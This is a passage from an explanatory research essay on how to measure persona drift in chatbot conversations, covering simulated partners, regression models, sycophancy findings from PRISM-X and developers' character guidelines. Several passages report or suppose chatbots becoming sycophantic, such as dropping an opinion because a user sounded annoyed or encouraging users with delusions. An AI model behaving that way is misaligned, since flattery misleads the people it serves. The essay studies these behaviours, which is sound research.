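Claude Sonnet 5 played the user and was also one of the ten models tested, so it was the only one that talked to a copy of itself. The benchmark can't show whether this affected Claude Sonnet 5's scores, because no other model played the user. The benchmark's uncertainty intervals also don't include the variation from rerunning the simulated user.

The opposite approach is to write the user's messages in advance. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, used 100 scripts with 100 user messages each, on entertainment, finance, mental health and medicine. Three models each answered every script once with no assigned persona, once with a sarcastic one and once with a cold one. Since the user's words were the same each time, any difference between a model's sarcastic and cold replies must come from the persona or from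 chance.

A scripted user can't respond to what the model says, so they may thank it for advice it refused to give or ask again about something it has just explained. A script also prevents the two speakers from reinforcing each other's habits, and this mutual reinforcement may cause much of the drift in live conversations. One compromise would be to record a live user's messages to one model and replay them to the others. Comparing the live and replayed conversations would show how much the user's reactions contribute to drift.

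Researchers can also keep the whole transcript constant, including the model's side, but this changes what they are measuring. Ding and colleagues compared 23 models by testing each one after a session in which Claude had written the assistant's replies. Most of the models were therefore continuing a conversation in which another model's words were presented as their own. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison doesn't show how each model would drift after writing its own replies.

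If the partner has to be live, it helps to specify its behaviour closely. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), a GPT-5.4 agent had to resolve ambiguous requests by questioning a simulated user. The agent's accuracy varied a good deal with the model playing the user when that user could improvise, but much less when the user had to answer from a fixed set of preferences.

### Adjusting for the partner's messages

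A researcher who has only one kind of partner can measure the warmth of each of the partner's messages and estimate statistically how much the model would have changed if that warmth had stayed the same. This estimate can be badly wrong when the partner is also responding to the model, because the drift then partly causes the partner's later messages.

Suppose the model ignores its partner and loses 1 point of warmth with each reply, with some random variation, while the partner copies the warmth of the model's last reply. Each reply will be about 1 point colder than the message it answers. If a researcher regresses the model's warmth on the turn number and the partner's latest warmth, the coefficient will be about 1 for the partner's warmth and about 0 for the turn number. The researcher will then attribute nearly all of the roughly 20 points lost over 20 turns to the partner, even though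 the partner was copying the model.

The partner's instructions don't have this problem, because the experimenter chooses them before the model has written anything. Comparing models by the partner they were assigned, as in the worked example, is therefore safer than comparing them by what the partner wrote.

When only the conversations are available, the actor–partner interdependence model does better than a simple adjustment. Psychologists developed it for research on couples, where one spouse's mood may depend both on their own mood the day before and on the other's. It consists of two linked equations. For a language model with warmth $M$ and a partner with warmth $P$ at turn $t$, they are

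$$M_t = c_M + a_M M_{t-1} + p_M P_{t-1} + e_t$$

$$P_t = c_P + a_P P_{t-1} + p_P M_{t-1} + u_t$$

The actor effects $a_M$ and $a_P$ measure how strongly each speaker's warmth depends on their own warmth one turn earlier, and the partner effects $p_M$ and $p_P$ measure how strongly it depends on the other speaker's. The constants $c_M$ and $c_P$ allow for steady changes, and $e_t$ and $u_t$ are what the equations don't explain. These remainders may be correlated, for instance if a sad subject affects both speakers.

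The equations would give the right answer in the example of the copying partner. The model's warmth depends on its own last reply ($a_M = 1$), falls by a point each turn ($c_M = -1$) and doesn't depend on the partner ($p_M = 0$). The partner follows the model ($p_P = 1$). The method can therefore estimate who follows whom, and how strongly, when both speakers are changing.

The regression can still attribute a fading persona to partner influence if the measurements are noisy. A judge model may misjudge the warmth of a reply that the partner then copies. The partner's message then serves as a second measurement of the model's earlier warmth, so the regression will show a positive partner effect even if the partner had no influence. A change of subject that affects one speaker a turn before the other can also produce a false effect.

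The actor–partner model also has trouble with partners who never change. If the partner stays at 30 throughout, $p_M P_{t-1}$ is the same at every turn, and the regression can't separate it from the constant $c_M$. A strong influence from a consistently cold partner would then look like a persona that fades by itself. So the model works best with partners who vary, and assigning partners is still the better way to measure a constant influence.

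Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, used a similar pair of equations to compare real and simulated users. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots based on Llama 3.1, then had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. A judge model scored every message for sycophancy, which for a user meant excessive praise, unwarranted agreement or seeking approval. It also scored how much each side tried to build a relationship. The table shows how much a 1-point rise in one speaker's score predicted the other's would change at the next turn:

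| Effect | Person as user | GPT-4o as user |
|---|---|---|
| User's sycophancy on the chatbot's | +0.151 | −0.084 |
| Chatbot's sycophancy on the user's | +0.057 | +0.057 |
| User's relationship-building on the chatbot's | +0.139 | −0.084 |
| Chatbot's relationship-building on the user's | +0.074 | −0.016 |

The chatbots became more sycophantic when human users did, but slightly less sycophantic when GPT-4o, simulating a user, became more so. A drift test that uses only simulated users could therefore find divergence where human users would have produced convergence.

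The chatbots may have responded differently to people and simulations because the two groups flattered them to different degrees. Real users averaged 1.18 for sycophancy, close to the minimum of 1, while simulated users averaged 3.41. A chatbot might return a little praise but become more reserved when the praise is excessive, whoever it comes from. If so, the two estimates describe different parts of one curve, and the assumption of linearity is wrong. Researchers could check this by instructing simulated users to flatter as rarely as real users do.

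A positive partner effect also doesn't guarantee that the speakers become more alike. The real users were less sycophantic than the chatbots, so if a chatbot's sycophancy rose along with its user's, the gap between them could stay the same.

### Controls in recent drift studies

Several drift studies from 2026 include some of these controls:

| Study | Partner | Reference for comparison | Each persona with each partner? |
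|---|---|---|---|
| Leins and colleagues | One calm friend | The model's own early turns | Only one partner |
| Ko and Geiping | Up to five other models | Self-play | No assigned personas |
| Luo and Laban | Three models | The model's answers before the conversation | No, each pairing had different personas, and they measured drift only between copies |
| Reani and colleagues | 100 fixed scripts | The same scripts with no assigned persona | Yes |
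| Ding and colleagues | Recorded coding sessions | Filler text | No assigned personas |

None of the five studies replaced the partner midway or deliberately placed partners on both sides of the model's baseline. Ko and Geiping came closest to placing partners on both sides, but they did not set each partner's manner, which came from its training.

If a cold persona grows warmer over 100 messages, it may be returning to the model's default or converging on a user who is warmer than it is. A small addition to the scripts of Reani and colleagues would separate these explanations. Each script would also have a version in a colder voice, with the same questions in the same order, and the user's messages would still not depend on the persona's replies.

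A live version need not be larger than existing studies either. Leins and colleagues ran 1,200 conversations, using four models, two student personas and six conditions, with 25 repeats of each combination. Five of the conditions were ways of preventing drift. A new study of the same size could instead use the six conditions for a calm friend, a friend as restless as the student, a friend more restless than the student, a change from the calm friend to the most restless one, the opposite change, and a student who writes a diary. A different model should also play the friend, because in their study DeepSeek V4 Flash played both the friend and, in a quarter of the conversations, the student.

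## Should adapting to a partner count as drift at all?

Whether convergence should count as drift depends on what the researcher is claiming. A researcher who claims that a persona fades as conversations grow longer has to rule out convergence, because the persona might not have changed with a different partner. That isn't necessary for the claim that a chatbot is cold to unfriendly users, since those users get a cold chatbot whatever the cause. The answer also depends on what changes. Anthropic expects its models to vary their tone with the person they are talking to, but not their values.

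### Two views of the same change

On one view, counting convergence as drift is a measurement error, because the model's persona has not changed. A formal model that turns casual with a casual user would still be formal with someone else.

The persona's return in a new conversation doesn't show that adapting to a partner isn't drift. Talking doesn't change a model's weights, so a persona that faded because its instructions lost influence would also return. By that standard, nothing that happens within a conversation would count as drift. A fairer test keeps the transcript and brings in a neutral partner, and the persona may not come back then.

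On the other view, adaptation counts as drift because people encounter a persona only through its behaviour. A trainee teacher whose simulated pupil has calmed down gets no practice with a restless one, even if the pupil would have stayed restless with somebody else. Ding and colleagues' definition of drift fits this view because it concerns only observable manner. However, a model that answers a joke with a joke would then be drifting too.

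### What the study claims

In the earlier worked example, a model's warmth fell from 60 to 50 with a cold partner, but it would have lost 2 of those 10 points even with a partner as warm as itself. The 2-point drop is the right figure for a claim that the persona fades as a conversation gets longer, while a claim about what cold users get should use the full 10 points.

A company may want to know how warm its model is with users on average. Suppose 30 per cent of users are cold and the rest are warm, and the model's warmth score ends at 50 with the cold users and 66 with the warm ones. The average is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 66, or 61.2, slightly above where the model started. The average looks fine, although 30 per cent of users get a noticeably colder model.

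The study by Leins and colleagues supports claims about simulated students paired with a calm listener better than claims about simulated students in general. The loss of ADHD symptoms matters to anyone planning such a pairing, whatever caused it, but the symptoms may not fade when the student talks to a restless friend.

To support a claim about particular users, a test needs a partner who resembles them. The chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' study responded differently to real users than to GPT-4o's imitations of them, so a test with only the simulated users would have shown how the chatbots treat GPT-4o rather than the real users.

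Even someone who cares only about behaviour needs to know its cause to change it. Limiting conversation length would help if the persona fades gradually, but would do little if the model converges on its partner in the first reply.

### Traits and situations

Personality psychologists have had a similar argument about people. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) describes the traditional view that people have traits that show in their behaviour everywhere. On this view, a conscientious person should be more conscientious than others in the library, the classroom and the dormitory. But from the 1920s on, researchers kept finding that a person's rank on a trait in one situation only weakly predicts their rank in another. Walter Mischel reviewed the evidence in a 1968 book whose conclusions he later called upsetting.

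Defenders of traits replied that single situations are noisy and that psychologists should average over many of them. If behaviour in any two situations has a correlation of $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the correlation between averages over two sets of $k$ situations:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If behaviour in single situations correlates at only 0.2, averages over 20 situations correlate at 4/4.8, or 0.83. People therefore differ reliably on average. Mischel and Shoda accept this, but object that averaging treats everything else about a person's behaviour as error. Two children may be equally aggressive on average even if one lashes out at peers and the other at adults.

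Their main evidence comes from a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours. They recorded how the child behaved in five situations: when another child teased or provoked them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. Because a situation tends to change nearly everyone's behavior in the same way, the researchers then compared each child with what was typical in that situation. The remaining differences formed the child's own pattern, or profile.

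One child was much more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, but less so than the others when a peer was friendly. Another was most aggressive when a peer was friendly. To see whether such profiles were stable, the researchers calculated each child's profile from two separate sets of occasions and correlated the two. If the variation were only noise, the average correlation would be zero. It was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly talk. These correlations are modest, so much of each child's variation was still unexplained.

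Mischel and Shoda also reanalysed observations of 63 college students. Those who considered themselves consistently conscientious were no more consistent from one situation to another than the other students. But their profiles had a stability correlation of nearly 0.5, while the other students' profiles were hardly stable at all. When people call themselves consistent, they may mean that they behave the same way each time a situation recurs.

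### A stable way of changing

If a personality includes a pattern of responses to situations, so can a persona. A model that reliably turns casual with casual users may have a perfectly stable one, and its casualness would be neither a measurement error nor drift. Drift would be a change in the pattern itself. Suppose a model's formality early in a conversation is 50 with a casual partner, 60 with a neutral one and 70 with a formal one. Later in the conversation, the pattern could be the same or could have changed in several ways:

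| | Casual partner | Neutral partner | Formal partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Late, no drift | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Late, less formal with everyone | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Late, more responsive to the partner | 40 | 60 | 80 |

In the last row, the average is still 60, but the partner now has twice as much influence. A test with only a neutral partner would miss this change. To detect it, an experimenter could copy a long conversation and have each kind of partner continue one of the copies.

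The analogy with people is limited because the children at the camp could have changed over the summer, whereas a model has the same weights in every new conversation. Its average response to casual users will therefore be much the same from one conversation to the next, and finding this wouldn't tell us much. Comparing early and late responses in the same conversation would tell us more.

The camp researchers also removed what was typical of each situation. If every chat model becomes 10 points less formal with casual users, only a larger or smaller change would be distinctive of a particular model. This step is necessary for judging whether a model has a character of its own, but not for judging whether its persona is stable.

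A stable pattern of responses can also be a bad one, as when a model encourages every user who has delusions and nobody else. Mischel and Shoda's theory can help determine whether such a model has drifted, but not whether its developer should change it.

### Tone and values

Developers have begun to state which kinds of variation they want. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of the character it aims to give its models, says that Claude "can naturally adapt its tone and approach to match different contexts", for example by being more playful in a casual chat and more precise in a technical one. Anthropic hopes that Claude's "core identity remains the same", and compares this to people who adjust their style to their listener. It also wants Claude's character to withstand role-play and persistent pressure.

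Anthropic hopes Claude will be open to other viewpoints, so Claude is in character when it gives up an opinion because a user made a good argument, but it is being sycophantic if it does so because the user sounded annoyed.

OpenAI relies more on rules than on a description of character. In October 2026 it rewrote its Model Spec, the public account of how its models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version has guidance on using conversations and memories to understand what people want, and on following social and professional norms. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Together, these rules suggest that a user's context may shape how the model replies, but a wish to please shouldn't shape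 its judgement.

The Spec also makes some defaults easier for users to change than others. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and notes that context alone can still override the weakest defaults, called guidelines, while a user must explicitly override stronger ones. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

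These are aims, and neither company says that its models fully meet them, but a researcher can compare a change against them. Suppose users ask a model whether to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. It might tell a casual user "nah, way too risky" and tell a formal one that it would advise against the investment. The tone differs but the advice is the same. If the model tells an enthusiastic user to go ahead, its judgement has changed, even if its tone stays formal. A single drift score based on embeddings could easily rate the first change as larger than the second, so a test should score tone and advice separately.

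It isn't always clear whether a change is one of style or character. Mowshowitz objects to OpenAI removing its sections on loving humanity and being curious as "style guidance", because he thinks loving humanity is not a matter of style. Anthropic lists intellectual curiosity as part of Claude's character. If a model became incurious with a bored user, Anthropic would have reason to call it a change of character, while OpenAI might see only a change of style. Flattery is also a borderline case, since it is a fault of tone when a model praises a good idea too warmly but misleads the user when the idea is bad.

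The distinction also works better for the assistant default than for assigned personas. Reani and colleagues gave models a sarcastic persona. If a sarcastic model becomes sincere with a sincere user, it has lost the one trait it was instructed to have, even if its opinions stay the same. For a model playing a socialist, the opinions matter more. Experimenters should therefore decide before the test which features each persona must keep.

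### When the instructions describe the wrong user

Sometimes a model can follow its instructions only by serving its user badly. In an exploratory study posted on an online forum, a researcher gave models system prompts that misdescribed the user. One prompt set the model up as a friendly helper for young children, but the user was an adult with questions about money. Other prompts misstated the user's expertise or level of English. The user was supposed to reveal the mistake only through hints, such as wondering whether to change pension provider.

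Llama 3.3 70B mostly kept to its instructions, sometimes even when the user asked it outright to change. DeepSeek V4 Pro was less predictable. In one conversation, it wrote in its reasoning that the user was discussing maternity leave and dividing investments, then planned to explain these in terms a child would understand. In another, its prompt described the user as an expert cardiologist, and it decided that it could drop the persona when the messages suggested otherwise. It adapted mainly when the prompt was wrong about the user's expertise, and did not seem to adapt to the user's age or level of English.

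The study is too small and too noisy to show how often models adapt. Llama went through 16 scenarios and DeepSeek completed only 7, with one run of each. The models that played the users often asked directly for simpler or more advanced answers instead of giving hints, and the judge models counted replies to these requests as adaptation. This may be why DeepSeek seemed to adapt more to expertise than to age. The two models also had different simulated users and judges, so their scores aren't comparable. When the researcher explicitly told Llama to adapt to the user, its average adaptation score fell from 5 to 4.25, which is a reason to distrust the scores.

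The researcher thinks the models kept the same persona and adjusted to what the user needed. This is plausible, and we would expect it if a persona includes a pattern of responses to different users. But the conversations are equally consistent with the model dropping the children's helper persona and returning to its assistant default. Having a child take over the conversation could help distinguish these explanations. A children's helper that had only adapted to an adult should go back to simple words, but an ordinary assistant might do so too if the child's age were obvious, so the test would also need a model with no persona for comparison.

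When the prompt describes a seven-year-old but the user is an adult asking about pensions, a model would score best on an ordinary drift test by continuing to explain them as if to a seven-year-old. Following the prompt could do more harm when it describes an adult and the user is a child, because the model may tell the child things that are fit only for adults.
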